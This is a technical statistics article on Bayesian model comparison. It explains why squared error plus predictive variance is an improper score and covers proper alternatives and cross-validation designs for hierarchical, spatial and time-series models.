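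This rule is much stricter than choosing the model with the lower score. In a large regression, adding one coefficient improves the leave-one-out log score by about (LR − 2)/2, where LR is the likelihood-ratio statistic. An improvement of 4 therefore requires a t statistic above about 3.2 in absolute value. A predictor with no effect passes about 0.2% of the time, compared with 16% if any improvement counts. Many weak but real effects also fail, and the choice of model then depends on other considerations, such as simplicity.

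Outliers can bias the estimated difference and inflate its standard error. Vehtari and Bockting's case study also includes reaction times from 18 sleep-deprived people. With normal errors, a model with a different slope for each person beat one with a common slope by 14.7, with a standard error of 9.3. Refitting for the few observations with high tail indices barely changed this result. A few outliers had widened the predictions for everyone else, so Vehtari and Bockting replaced the normal errors with a heavier-tailed Student's t distribution. The difference rose to 45 and its standard error fell to 8.6. The first comparison had looked uncertain mainly because normal errors fit the data poorly in both models.

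### What cross-validation estimates, and optimism after selection

Cross-validation estimates how well a model fitted to the present data would predict new data from the same process. It need not assume that any of the models is true, because the left-out observations stand in for the new data. But there are only n of these, and they may be unrepresentative. The resulting uncertainty is often larger than the uncertainty about the parameters, which the model's assumptions help reduce. For a simple, well-specified model, Vehtari considers examining the posterior of a coefficient more informative than cross-validating the model with and without it.

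Choosing the best of many models can make its estimated score much too optimistic. Suppose twenty models predict equally well and their estimated totals have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best of them will appear about 3.7 better than the average by chance. Models fitted to the same data do not have independent errors, so the size of this apparent gain is hard to work out by hand.

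The loo package checks for this problem when an analyst compares more than 11 models. It recomputes the differences from the model with the median score, estimates whether chance could explain the best model's lead, and warns the user if so.

Another safeguard is to cross-validate the selection. In each fold, the analyst repeats the entire search using only the remaining data, then scores the selected model on the left-out block. *cv* (Fox and Monette, 2026) describes an R package that does this for procedures that choose predictors, transformations or competing models. With ten outer folds, ten inner folds and 50 candidate models, this nested cross-validation takes 5,000 fits, or 500 if the inner scores come from Pareto-smoothed weights. Vehtari notes that it measures the overfitting from selection but does not remove it. He prefers to avoid selection where possible by fitting one model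 with all the predictors and a prior under which only some of the effects are large.

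## Why squared error plus variance is not a proper score

Gneiting and Raftery showed in 2005 that the PMCC is not a proper score, because a forecaster can do better under it by stating a distribution other than the true one.

### The best forecast is a single value

Suppose an outcome y comes from a distribution with mean m and variance s², and a forecast has mean μ and variance v. The forecast's contribution to the PMCC is (y − μ)² + v. Averaged over the possible outcomes, this is

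s² + (m − μ)² + v.

The forecaster cannot change s². The term (μ − m)² is zero when μ = m, and v is smallest at zero. A forecaster who knows the true distribution therefore gets the best expected score, s², by predicting m with zero variance. Reporting the true distribution gives a worse expected score of 2s².

A prediction of a single value that misses the true mean by δ has an expected score of s² + δ², so it still scores better than the true distribution whenever δ is less than s.

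The squared error on a real outcome already includes the true noise, so adding the predictive variance v adds a second measure of spread that nobody has checked against the data. Lindgren explains that the formula looks reasonable because it has the form of squared bias plus variance, the usual breakdown of expected squared error. But that breakdown needs the true variance, and v is only the variance implied by the forecast.

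Gneiting and Raftery also warn against scoring a forecast by the average squared distance between the outcome and a draw from the forecast. By the algebra in Laud and Ibrahim's derivation, this equals (y − μ)² + v, so it is the same score as squared error plus variance. Unlike the CRPS, it does not subtract half the average distance between two draws. The corresponding term here, half the average squared distance between two draws, is exactly v, so subtracting it would leave plain squared error, which ignores the width of the forecast.

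### No weight k repairs it

Under D_k, the expected contribution of a forecast is

k/(k + 1) × [s² + (m − μ)²] + v.

The weight changes only the expected squared error, so v = 0 is still best for every k. Reducing k makes the problem worse. With k = 1, predicting a single value scores better than predicting the true distribution, even if that value misses the mean by up to 1.41s.

Multiplying v by a different constant does not help. The expected score is linear in v, so it is smallest at v = 0 if the constant is positive and has no minimum if the constant is negative. A constant of zero gives plain squared error, which ignores v. The deviance version for counts has the same fault, because its fit term depends on the forecast only through the mean and its penalty is zero when the forecast is a single value.

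With binary data the variance is μ(1 − μ), so a forecaster cannot state it separately, but the PMCC can still be lowered by misstating the mean. Each observation adds |y − μ| to the PMCC. If the event has probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.30. The score is one minus the probability that the forecast gave to the observed outcome. Gneiting and Raftery call the corresponding score for densities the linear score and show that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". With finite k, the best forecast is still 0 or 1, whichever is more likely.

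### A normal outcome and an overdispersed count

The table gives the expected scores of four normal forecasts when the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. All four have the correct mean, and one has zero variance, so it predicts a single value.

| Forecast variance | Squared error plus variance | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.798 | infinite |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.610 | 2.226 |
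| 1 (true) | 2 | 0.564 | 1.419 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.584 | 1.516 |

The CRPS and the log score both rank the true forecast first, but the sum ranks narrower forecasts higher. The forecast with variance 0.25 has a 95% interval from −0.98 to 0.98, which contains the outcome only 67% of the time, yet on the sum it beats the true forecast by 0.75 for each observation. The two forecasts have the same mean, and therefore the same squared error on every data set, so this margin does not depend on the data or on k.

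For counts, the choice is often between a Poisson distribution, whose variance must equal its mean, and a negative binomial distribution, whose variance can be larger. Suppose the counts have mean 5 and variance 10. Both forecasts have mean 5, so both have an expected squared error of 10. The Poisson forecast adds a variance of 5, for a total of 15. The negative binomial with the right variance adds 10, for a total of 20, and loses. The Dawid–Sebastiani score reverses the order:

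Poisson: 10/5 + log 5 = 3.61

Negative binomial: 10/10 + log 10 = 3.30

The deviance version of the criterion also picks the Poisson, because the fit terms are identical and the penalty is about 0.5 for the Poisson and 1 for the negative binomial.

The sum misleads when the worse model's predictive variance is too small, but not when it is too large. For example, if the counts had mean 5 and variance 2, the Poisson forecast would score 7 on average and a forecast with the right variance would score 4, so the sum would choose correctly.

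An analyst can often spot the problem by comparing G with P, which should be about equal for a well-specified model with few parameters. The Poisson forecast has a G of 10 and a P of 5 per observation, which suggests that it understates the variance by half.

### Can a fitted model be overconfident?

A defender of the PMCC can reply that this argument applies to forecasters who choose what to state, whereas a fitted model's variance comes from the data through the likelihood. Too low a noise variance would make the observed data very improbable, so the posterior would concentrate on higher values.

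For normal models with a constant variance, this reply is right. Suppose a regression's predictions have a mean squared error of τ², which includes the noise and the effect of anything the regression leaves out. With plenty of data and a vague prior, the posterior for the noise variance settles near τ². The PMCC per observation is then close to 2τ², and the Dawid–Sebastiani score is close to 1 + log τ². Both increase with τ², so they rank the models the same way. If the noise variance is 1 and a regression omits a predictor that accounts for another 0.25, the PMCC rises from 2 to 2.5 and the Dawid–Sebastiani score from 1 to 1.22.

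The cement and vapor pressure regressions are of this kind, which may be why the fault got little attention at first. The models do not have to be nested, but the analyst must either estimate the noise variance from the data or fix it at the same value in every model. If one model fixes it at 4 and another with the same predictions fixes it at 1, the second scores 3 lower per observation, whatever the data.

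The reply is much weaker when the candidate models differ in how they model the variance. Fitting by likelihood gives the best variance that a model's form allows, which may still be far too low.

**Variance functions.** Suppose half the observations have a covariate value x = 1 and half have x = 3, and the standard deviation of the noise equals x. The true variances are then 1 and 9. Three normal models all predict the mean correctly but assume that the variance is constant, proportional to x or proportional to x². With plenty of data, the likelihood gives these variances and average scores:

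| Assumed variance | Fitted variance at x = 1 | Fitted variance at x = 3 | Squared error plus variance | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.61 |
| Proportional to x | 2 | 6 | 9 | 2.24 |
| Proportional to x² (true) | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2.10 |

The PMCC wrongly chooses the model with variance proportional to x, and it cannot distinguish the true model from the one with constant variance. It chooses the proportional model because fitting that model by likelihood matches the average ratio of squared error to x, which makes its average variance 4 instead of 5. Comparing G with P would not reveal the problem with the constant-variance model, because G and P agree on average even though that model's variance is wrong for every observation.

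Suppose the errors follow a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and scale 1, which has variance 3. An analyst fits this t model, a normal model and a Laplace model, which has a sharp peak and moderately heavy tails. The normal fit matches the average squared error, so its variance is also 3. The Laplace fit matches the average absolute error, which here implies a variance of only 2.43.

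| Error distribution | Squared error plus variance | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t (true) | 6.00 | 1.774 |
| Laplace | 5.43 | 1.791 |
| Normal | 6.00 | 1.968 |

The PMCC again ranks the true model behind a narrower one. It also gives the true model and the normal the same score, although their log scores differ by 0.19 per observation, or about 19 over a hundred observations.

If the analyst estimates the degrees of freedom and the posterior gives any probability to values of 2 or less, P is infinite, because a t distribution with so few degrees of freedom has infinite variance. The PMCC then rejects the t model however well it predicts. An estimate of P from a finite set of draws will still be finite, but it will not converge as the number of draws increases.

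**Overdispersed counts.** The Poisson model in the earlier example is in the same position after fitting. The likelihood sets its mean near 5, so its variance must also be near 5. The negative binomial model can match the extra variation, but this adds 5 per observation to its PMCC. With 100 counts, the Poisson model has the lower PMCC by about 500, and the gap grows with more data. This is probably the most common of the three cases in practice, because analysts usually consider a negative binomial model when they suspect that the variance exceeds the mean.

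Proper scores can be used for model choice even without the proper priors that the PMCC's users often want to avoid. In 2015, Dawid and Musio proposed using a homogeneous score, which does not change when the density is multiplied by a constant. As *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data Using Proper Scoring Rules* (2017) explains, the arbitrary constant in an improper prior then drops out. The analyst predicts each observation from the earlier ones and applies the score to each prediction. In simulations with Poisson and negative binomial models, *Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules* (2024) found that this procedure consistently selected the true model.

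### Leaving each observation out

The criterion of Marriott, Spencer and Pettitt (2001), in *A Bayesian Approach to Selecting Covariates for Prediction*, is the PMCC with each observation left out of its own prediction:

Σ [(yᵢ − μ₋ᵢ)² + v₋ᵢ],

where μ₋ᵢ and v₋ᵢ are the predictive mean and variance for observation i from the model fitted to all the others. Mitchell and Beauchamp's earlier version takes the average instead of the sum and then a square root, so it ranks models identically. Piironen and Vehtari write the criterion more generally, with blocks of data left out.

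Marriott and colleagues wanted to choose a regression for prediction when nobody believes that any candidate is the true model. They used proper conjugate priors, which give an easily computed formula. They also derived a way to update the criterion when the analyst drops a predictor, so a search through many regressions does not require a full calculation for each.

Because each prediction leaves out yᵢ, the squared error is no longer too small. But if the observations are independent and the true distribution of yᵢ has mean m and variance s², the expected contribution is

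s² + (m − μ₋ᵢ)² + v₋ᵢ.

With cross-validation, the score is still squared error plus predictive variance, the expression in Gneiting and Raftery's argument. For a given predictive mean, it falls as the variance falls. Cross-validation changes only which data the forecast uses.

With 101 counts of true mean 5 and variance 10, the average scores per observation are roughly as follows, treating the negative binomial's extra variation as known:

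| Model | Ordinary PMCC | Cross-validated version |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 14.95 | 15.15 |
| Negative binomial | 20.00 | 20.20 |

Leaving the observation out raises both scores by about 0.2 and has almost no effect on the margin of 5. In a normal regression with constant variance, where the likelihood keeps the variance estimate realistic, the cross-validated version is an improvement because it doubles the penalty on extra coefficients. Regressions with conjugate priors are usually of this kind, so the remaining fault does little harm in the setting that Marriott and colleagues chose.

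### Dividing by the variance and adding its logarithm

The repair is to replace (y − μ)² + v with

(y − μ)²/v + log v,

which is the Dawid–Sebastiani score. Write A for the expected squared error, s² + (m − μ)². The expected score is A/v + log v, and its derivative with respect to v is −A/v² + 1/v, which is zero when v = A. The best variance to state is therefore the expected squared error itself. If the forecast mean is right, this is the true variance s². If the mean is wrong, the best variance is larger, because it has to allow for the error in the mean. With v = A the score equals 1 + log A, which is smallest when μ = m. A forecaster who knows the truth can do no better than to state the true mean and variance.

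Both changes are necessary. If a score divides by v without adding the logarithm, a forecaster can keep lowering it by stating a larger variance. RDocumentation lists this score among its scores for count data as the normalized squared error score. It is a useful check because it averages 1 when the mean and variance are right, but the smallest value is not the best. The 2004 criterion of Chen, Dey and Ibrahim, as Vehtari and Ojanen give it, also divides by the variance without adding a logarithm, so it may favor models whose predictive variance is too large.

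The repaired score uses the same μᵢ and vᵢ as the PMCC, so it needs no extra inputs. Lindgren concludes that there is "no practical reason" to use the improper version. Like spBayes, the package spNNGP returns the repaired score, with its sign reversed, alongside G + P (R Documentation, *spDiag*).

However, spNNGP computes both scores from replicates of the data used in the fit, and the repaired score is more vulnerable than the PMCC to this double use of data. In a normal regression with vague priors and equal leverages, each extra coefficient raises the log-variance part by about 2 and lowers the squared-error part by about 2, leaving almost no penalty on extra coefficients. With 100 observations, adding a useless fourth coefficient to a regression with three improves the in-sample repaired score about two times in three, compared with about one time in three for the PMCC.

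The earlier example, in which a fourth coefficient reduced the residual sum of squares from 100 to 98.5, shows what happens when the analyst also leaves each observation out. Treating all observations alike, the scores are:

| Repaired score | Three coefficients | Four coefficients | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample | 100.3 | 99.0 | larger model |
| Leave-one-out | 106.1 | 106.7 | smaller model |

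The in-sample repaired score therefore treats the variance soundly, but it loses what protection the PMCC gave against useless predictors. Leave-one-out prediction restores that protection, and the weighted draws described earlier give μ₋ᵢ and v₋ᵢ without refitting the model.

For binary data, an even simpler repair is to drop the variance term. Squared error on a yes/no outcome is the Brier score, which is strictly proper because the probability of a yes determines the whole distribution.

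The repaired score can also account for correlation between observations. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) defines it for a vector of outcomes, replacing 1/v with the inverse of the predictive covariance matrix and log v with the logarithm of that matrix's determinant. Two models that differ only in their correlations can receive different scores under this version, but not under the PMCC.

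In the Student's t example, the repaired score gives the true model and the normal model the same value, 2.10, and only a score that uses the whole distribution separates them. R-universe's *Prediction scores* notes that the repaired score is convenient when the predictive density is hard to compute, but that skewness tends to affect it because it derives from the normal distribution, which is symmetric. The leave-one-out log score avoids both limitations if the model supplies a density for each observation, as most regression and count models do.

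## Random effects, spatial data and time series

Gelfand and Ghosh proposed their criterion for hierarchical models, in which some parameters, called random effects, are draws from a distribution that the analyst estimates from the data. A model of air pollution might have a random effect for every monitoring site, and a model of exam results might have one for every school. In these models, "a repeat of the observed data set" has more than one meaning, and the criterion's value depends on which one the analyst adopts.

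### Conditional and marginal replicates

A conditional replicate keeps the effects estimated for the observed sites and redraws only the measurement errors, as if the same sites were measured again. A marginal replicate also redraws the site effects from their distribution, as if new sites of the same kind were measured. The formulas for G and P are the same for both kinds of replicate, but μᵢ and vᵢ differ.

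Likelihood-based criteria involve the same choice between conditional and marginal versions. Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, point out that analysts often leave this choice to their software without noticing. Users of the general sampling programs BUGS, JAGS and Stan typically get conditional versions, while users of the psychometrics programs blavaan and Mplus get marginal ones.

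### One observation per site

Suppose each site has a single observation, yᵢ = wᵢ + eᵢ, where wᵢ is the site effect and eᵢ is noise. Both are normal with mean zero, their variances add up to 1, and a share s of the total comes from the site effect. If the analyst knows s, the posterior for wᵢ has mean s·yᵢ and variance s(1 − s). A conditional replicate adds fresh noise with variance 1 − s, so

μᵢ = s·yᵢ and vᵢ = s(1 − s) + (1 − s) = 1 − s².

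The squared error is (1 − s)²yᵢ², which averages (1 − s)². Adding the variance gives

(1 − s)² + 1 − s² = 2(1 − s).

A marginal replicate has mean 0 and variance 1, so its squared error and variance both average 1. The table gives averages per observation.

| Share s | G, conditional | P, conditional | PMCC, conditional | PMCC, marginal | Leave-one-out log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.42 |
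| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.42 |

The observations are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for every value of s, so no amount of such data can distinguish these models. The conditional PMCC nevertheless strongly favors a large s. When s = 0.9, the model attributes almost all of each observation to its site, so its replicates nearly reproduce the data. Changing k does not help, because (1 − s)² and 1 − s² both fall as s rises.

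Usually s is unknown, and here its posterior is the same as its prior. With a uniform prior on s between 0 and 1, the conditional PMCC averages 1 per observation. Over 100 sites, a model with site effects would score about 100 and a model without them about 200. An analyst might take this as strong evidence that the sites differ, although the data contain no evidence of that.

The conditional score becomes informative when each site has repeated measurements. With 20 measurements per site and s = 0.5, the conditional PMCC is 1 per observation with site effects and 2 without. Leaving out one measurement at a time gives expected squared errors of 0.525 with site effects and 1 without. Both methods therefore rank the model with site effects first, which is the right ranking for predicting further measurements at the same sites. For a single measurement at a new site, the two models give identical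 forecasts.

### Millar's comparison

In the example with one observation per site, leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same score for every s because removing yᵢ removes all the information about wᵢ. According to Merkle and colleagues, Millar showed in 2018 that leaving out an observation turns the conditional forecast into the marginal one whenever each random effect has only one observation.

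WAIC, which approximates the leave-one-out log score from a single fit, does not have this property when it uses the conditional likelihood. In the example it averages 1.42 for s = 0, 1.32 for s = 0.5 and 0.61 for s = 0.9, so it has the same fault as the conditional PMCC. Millar studied overdispersed counts, where analysts often give every count its own random effect, and found that conditional WAIC estimated the predictive loss unreliably and could favor the wrong model in simulations.

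Millar also found that conditional leave-one-out computed from a single fit was numerically unstable. The site example shows why. The tail index of the weights is the posterior variance of wᵢ divided by the noise variance, s(1 − s)/(1 − s), which equals s. At s = 0.9 it is well above the limit of 0.7. Averaging the likelihood over the random effect before computing the weights removes the problem here, because every draw gives yᵢ the same density and all the weights are equal. Millar recommends using this marginal likelihood wherever feasible.

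Merkle and colleagues give an example that uses one estimated effect from each of eight schools that ran coaching programs for a college admission test. After multiplying the estimates by 4, they obtained 86.0 for leave-one-out cross-validation, 85.5 for marginal WAIC and 68.7 for conditional WAIC (all on a scale of twice the log score). Lower values are better on this scale, so conditional WAIC makes the model look much better than it is.

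The choice between marginal and conditional criteria can also reverse a ranking. The same paper compares nine factor models of the test scores of 295 Dutch students, with a random effect for each student's ability. The two models with the best marginal DIC had the worst conditional DIC. The paper recommends marginal criteria as the default because psychologists usually want conclusions that hold beyond the people in the sample.

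### Spatial models and the nugget

A spatial model replaces the independent site effects with a surface, so that nearby sites have similar effects. Many such models also include a nugget, which is independent measurement noise at each observation. If the nugget variance is τ², the model is right and its parameters are known, the conditional PMCC averages exactly 2τ² per observation. Smoothness of the surface does not matter, because a more flexible surface lowers G by as much as it raises P. (The number of coefficients cancels in the same way in a regression with known variance.)

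The score therefore mostly reflects how much of the variation a model assigns to noise. A model without a nugget assigns none, so its surface passes through every observation, its conditional replicate equals the data, and its PMCC is zero for any dataset.

Suppose the sites come in close pairs, with each pair far from the others. The true surface has variance 0.5 and correlation 0.99 within a pair, and the nugget variance is also 0.5. Two observations in a pair then have a correlation of 0.495. The table gives average scores per observation for the true model and two models that have no nugget. The last column is the Dawid–Sebastiani score for predicting each observation from its partner.

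| Model | PMCC, conditional | PMCC, marginal | Leave-one-out Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 1 | 2 | 0.72 |
| No nugget, correlation 0.99 | 0 | 2 | 46.3 |
| No nugget, correlation 0.495 | 0 | 2 | 0.72 |

The second model assumes that each observation almost exactly predicts its partner, and its forecasts are very poor. The third model's forecasts at the observed sites are as good as those of the true model. The conditional PMCC gives both a perfect score. The marginal PMCC cannot distinguish the three models, because it depends only on the mean and total variance at each site. It can help to choose covariates, but it does not assess the spatial correlation, which is often the reason for fitting a spatial model.

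Another mistake is to compare one model's conditional score with another's marginal score. In this example, the true model's score is 1 or 2 depending on the type of replicate, so the model could appear better than an identical copy of itself by 1 per observation.

If there are enough pairs of nearby sites to identify the nugget, and every candidate model includes a nugget, the likelihood keeps the nugget estimate realistic and the conditional PMCC is less misleading. It is still a poor guide to predictions at unmonitored places, because it is computed only from predictions at monitored sites.

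### Latent states in time series

Many time series models treat each observation as an unobserved state plus noise, where the state changes over time. The states are random effects, one for each time point, so the same difficulty arises. Liu and Rue (2022), in *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models*, simulate such a series, in which each state is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random change with variance 1, and the observation noise has variance 0.01.

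The conditional PMCC for this model averages 0.02 per observation, twice the noise variance, yet its one-step-ahead forecasts have an expected squared error of 1.02. A regression of each observation on the previous one, with no latent states, forecasts almost equally well, also with an expected squared error of 1.02. But the replicate in this regression usually starts from the actual previous value, so the regression's PMCC averages about 2.04, roughly a hundred times that of the latent-state model.

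Leave-one-out is a much better guide than the conditional PMCC, but it also underestimates forecast error, because the model can use the points on both sides of the missing one. Its expected squared error in this series is 0.57. Liu and Rue found that leave-one-out matched a forecast only about 0.4 steps ahead, while real forecasts are at least one step ahead.

### Matching what is left out to the forecast

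Cross-validation has to match the kind of forecast the analyst wants. *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid*, a 2018 post on a statistics blog, notes that leave-one-out can be valid or invalid for the same kind of time series model, depending on the prediction task, and that the same is true of AIC, DIC and WAIC.

With grouped data, cross-validation can leave out single observations or whole groups. Leaving out one student tests predictions for other students in the same schools, while leaving out a school tests predictions for new schools. Marginal criteria also depend on how the data are divided, and *A numerically stable online implementation and exploration of WAIC* (2021) warns that combining a marginal likelihood with the wrong division can lead WAIC to choose an incorrect model.

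For spatial data, an analyst can leave out single sites to test how well a model fills in gaps between monitors. Testing predictions for a region without monitors calls for leaving out contiguous blocks, often while also removing a buffer of neighboring sites from the fit. Time series with correlated noise need similar treatment. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Radial Velocity Analysis Using Leave-one-out Cross-validation* (2026), which studies measurements used to detect planets around other stars, points out that a model can partly predict a missing measurement by interpolating between its neighbors. This makes leave-one-out less sensitive to slow variation, so the paper recommends leaving out contiguous stretches instead.

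Complex models may have no obvious groups to leave out, so Liu and Rue's software forms them automatically. Along with each observation, it removes those whose underlying means are most strongly correlated with its own. In the simulated series, removing the nearest neighbor on each side made the test about as hard as forecasting one step ahead, but Liu and Rue warn that this correspondence is specific to the model. The software approximates the results of all the refits from one full fit, which made the method feasible for 127,224 monthly records of dengue fever in Brazil. Leave-one-out scores were slightly better for models with water-supply covariates, while leave-group-out scores were better for models with urbanization covariates.

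The automatic groups depend on a fitted model, so Liu and Rue advise using the same groups for every candidate model. Otherwise a model could score better simply because its own groups made its test easier.

### Leaving out the future

For forecasts, the natural design is leave-future-out cross-validation. The analyst fits the model to the first L observations and forecasts the next one, then adds that observation to the data, forecasts the one after it, and so on. The log scores of these forecasts add up to

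−Σ log p(yᵢ₊₁ | y₁, …, yᵢ), for i from L to n − 1.

If L is zero, the sum is minus the log marginal likelihood, so it is sensitive to the prior. Starting after L observations removes most of this sensitivity. The early forecasts still come from short series, so the total may understate how well the model will forecast after seeing all the data.

Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, reduce the number of model fits by reweighting posterior draws. They fit the model to the first L observations and weight each draw by the density it assigns to the observations added since. When the tail index of the weights exceeds 0.7, they refit the model and reset the weights. In simulations with 200 observations, they refitted at no more than about 3% of the time points.

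They applied the method to 98 annual water levels of Lake Huron, with L = 20 and a model that uses the previous four years. The exact leave-future-out log score was 93.5, the approximation gave 93.6 after three refits, and leave-one-out gave 88.9. In their simulations, leave-one-out was also too optimistic, especially when the series had a trend. This bias matters only if it differs between the candidates, and the simulations suggest that it is risky to compare a model with a trend to one without.

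*Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026) considers models trained on many series at once. The usual method holds out the end of every series. The paper's alternative also holds out whole series, so the model is tested on the future of series it did not train on. The paper compares the methods on 11 data sets with 10 neural network designs, withholding 30% of the series until the final test to imitate new series appearing later.

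In one study, choosing models by holding out whole series gave better forecasts than holding out only the end of each series, though holding out the end gave slightly more accurate estimates of the forecast error. The method that best estimates a model's error is therefore not always the best for choosing a model. The study scored point forecasts by absolute error, so it does not show whether the same holds for probabilistic forecasts.

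### Scoring a block jointly or point by point

After leaving out a block, the analyst can score each observation in it separately and add up the scores (pointwise scoring), or score the whole block as one outcome using its joint density. Suppose the model predicts two observations that each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The outcomes (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have a pointwise log score of 2.84. Their joint log scores are 1.53 and 11.01, because opposite signs are very unlikely under the model.

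In the site example, if each site has two observations and s = 0.5, leaving out whole sites and scoring pointwise gives the same result with and without site effects. The joint score favors the model with site effects by 0.14 per site on average, or 14 over a hundred sites.

Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, compared pointwise and joint scoring for time series. They simulated 500 data sets and used ten-fold cross-validation to choose between a model with a useful covariate and one without it. With independent observations, the two performed about equally. As dependence between observations grew, pointwise scoring chose the worse model much more often, while the error rate of joint scoring hardly changed.

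The true expected scores, which they could compute because they had simulated the data, showed the same pattern. The pointwise score therefore measures something different from the joint score, and the joint score is the one by which the model was called worse. They still suggest that scoring blocks jointly may be the better way to choose a model, even for an analyst who needs only one-step forecasts. For weakly dependent data, they recommend starting with the simpler pointwise methods and relying on them if the result is clear.

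Cooper, Vehtari and Forbes (2025), in *Joint leave-group-out cross-validation in Bayesian spatial models*, extended the comparison to spatial data on a grid of 576 sites. In most of their simulations, each value depends on the average of its neighbors' values, with a strength ρ between 0 and 1. They left out square blocks of 1 to 64 sites, each surrounded by a buffer one site wide.

In one experiment, the choice was between two covariates with true effects of 1 and 0.9, with 1,000 simulated data sets for each setting. When ρ was 0.5 or less, block size and whether scoring was pointwise or joint made little difference. When ρ was 0.75 or more, larger blocks made pointwise scoring less accurate and joint scoring moderately more accurate. In another experiment, the candidates differed in whether diagonal neighbors counted as neighbors. Joint scoring led to the correct choice more often than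 pointwise scoring whenever there was any spatial dependence. Larger blocks leave less data for the fit, and accuracy usually fell for the largest blocks when the candidates differed in the shape of their covariance function.

The advantage comes about because, when dependence is strong, the pointwise score difference between two models varies more across data sets relative to its average, and so has the wrong sign more often.

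They also analyzed two real data sets. For childhood vaccination in 1,156 Australian areas, they compared 15 models using 12 blocks. The estimated ρ was 0.86, and the joint differences were less variable, relative to their size, for nearly all 105 pairs of models. For lung cancer in 67 Pennsylvania counties, the estimated ρ was 0.58 and the two kinds of scoring gave similar results. For each data set, both kinds of scoring selected the same best model.

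The simulations compared only spatial models, and only under the log score, so they do not show how joint scoring performs when one candidate ignores spatial dependence. Joint scoring also requires a joint predictive density, which some methods, such as random forests, do not readily provide.

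## Experiments that compare the choices with out-of-sample performance

The most direct test of a selection criterion is to let it choose a model and then score that model on new data. Piironen and Vehtari ran this test on the PMCC, its cross-validated version and D_1, along with ten-fold cross-validation and several other methods. Other researchers simulate data from a known model and count how often each criterion selects it, which is a different test because a wrong model can sometimes forecast as well as the true one.

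### Searching among a hundred predictors

Piironen and Vehtari simulated normal regressions with 100 possible predictors, of which only 15 affect the response. The predictors come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within each group and none between groups. One group has strong effects, a second has effects half as large, and a third has effects a quarter as large. Noise always makes up about 30% of the variance of the response. For each correlation, they generated 50 data sets at each sample size (100, 200 and 400 observations).

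Forward search chose the predictors for six criteria: the PMCC, its cross-validated version, D_1, ten-fold cross-validation of the log score, WAIC and DIC. The search starts from a regression with no predictors and at each step adds the one that most improves the criterion. The benchmark was Bayesian model averaging, which averages the predictions of many regressions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of choosing one. Under its prior, the expected number of relevant predictors was about nine out of 100. The log score of every chosen model was then computed on 1,000 new observations.

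With 100 observations, all six methods overfitted badly. Whatever the correlation, the regressions they chose predicted about as poorly as one with no predictors, and sometimes worse. The loss is large, because the true regression improves the log score by 0.60 per new observation over one with no predictors. The six methods did reasonably well only with 400 observations.

No method selected a model that predicted better on average than model averaging, though single regressions beat it slightly on some data sets. Two other simple rules did much better than the six criteria when data were scarce. One selects the regression with the highest posterior probability, and the other keeps every predictor whose posterior probability of belonging in the regression is at least one half.

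### Why a stronger penalty did not help

The PMCC and cross-validation both failed, although cross-validation has the stronger penalty. A rough calculation, with uncorrelated predictors and a known noise variance, suggests that a penalty suited to one comparison is much too weak for the best of 85. The largest chi-squared value among 85 useless predictors is typically about 7, which is far above the thresholds of the PMCC (1) and cross-validation (2), and also above BIC's (4.61).

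In the same calculation, adding that predictor appears to improve the leave-one-out log score by (7 − 2)/2 = 2.5, but it would worsen the total log score on 100 fresh observations by 7/2 = 3.5. A single step therefore makes the leave-one-out score too optimistic by 6. If the search adds every useless predictor that passes the threshold of 2, it adds about 13, and the score becomes too optimistic by about 35 in total, or 0.35 per observation.

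The experimental results were worse than this calculation implies, probably because the noise variance was unknown. A predictor that fits the noise lowers the estimated noise variance, which lets the next predictor enter more easily and makes the forecasts too narrow.

More data make it easier to distinguish real effects from chance ones. When the predictors are uncorrelated, the weakest useful ones have coefficients of about 0.15. With 100 observations, their t statistics are typically around 1.5, well below 2.65, the largest among the useless predictors. With 400 observations, they are around 3.

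Piironen and Vehtari measured the optimism by plotting the cross-validated score beside the score on new data at every step of the search. The two agree on average for the regression with no predictors and for the one with all 100, since neither involves selection. In between, the cross-validated score is much better than the score on new data. The gap shrinks as the sample grows but is still visible at 400 observations. They report very similar behavior when WAIC, DIC or any of the three squared-error criteria guides the search.

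They also point out that a biased criterion can still choose well, because it only has to put the models in the right order. A biased criterion that varies little from one data set to the next can choose better than an unbiased one that varies a lot. The PMCC is a biased estimate of predictive performance, but it did not have this advantage in their experiments, where both it and its cross-validated version varied a good deal.

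### The crime data and a safer way to simplify

The results on the real data sets were similar. Piironen and Vehtari applied the squared-error criteria to only one of the five, because the other four have yes/no outcomes. That data set has 1,992 observations of crime rates and 102 predictors. They split it at random 50 times, used 100, 200 or 400 observations to choose a regression, and tested the choice on the rest. All six criteria again tended to overfit, especially with small samples, and model averaging again predicted best.

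An analyst may still want a small model, for example because measuring every predictor is expensive. Projection did best at finding one. It fits the small regression to the averaged model's predictions instead of to the data. The small regression's noise variance is the averaged model's noise variance plus the average squared difference between the two models' fitted values, so a useless predictor cannot lower the noise estimate below the averaged model's. With 100 observations, projection found regressions with 10 to 15 predictors that forecast almost as well as model averaging.

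Cross-validation did work well for deciding how many predictors to keep. The procedure repeats the whole search in each fold and compares only model sizes, so with 100 predictors it compares 101 candidates, while a full forward search compares 5,050 regressions. On the real data sets, this introduced no substantial selection bias if the analyst required a 95% probability that the loss in log score was within a chosen tolerance. Some bias remained when the required probability was 50%.

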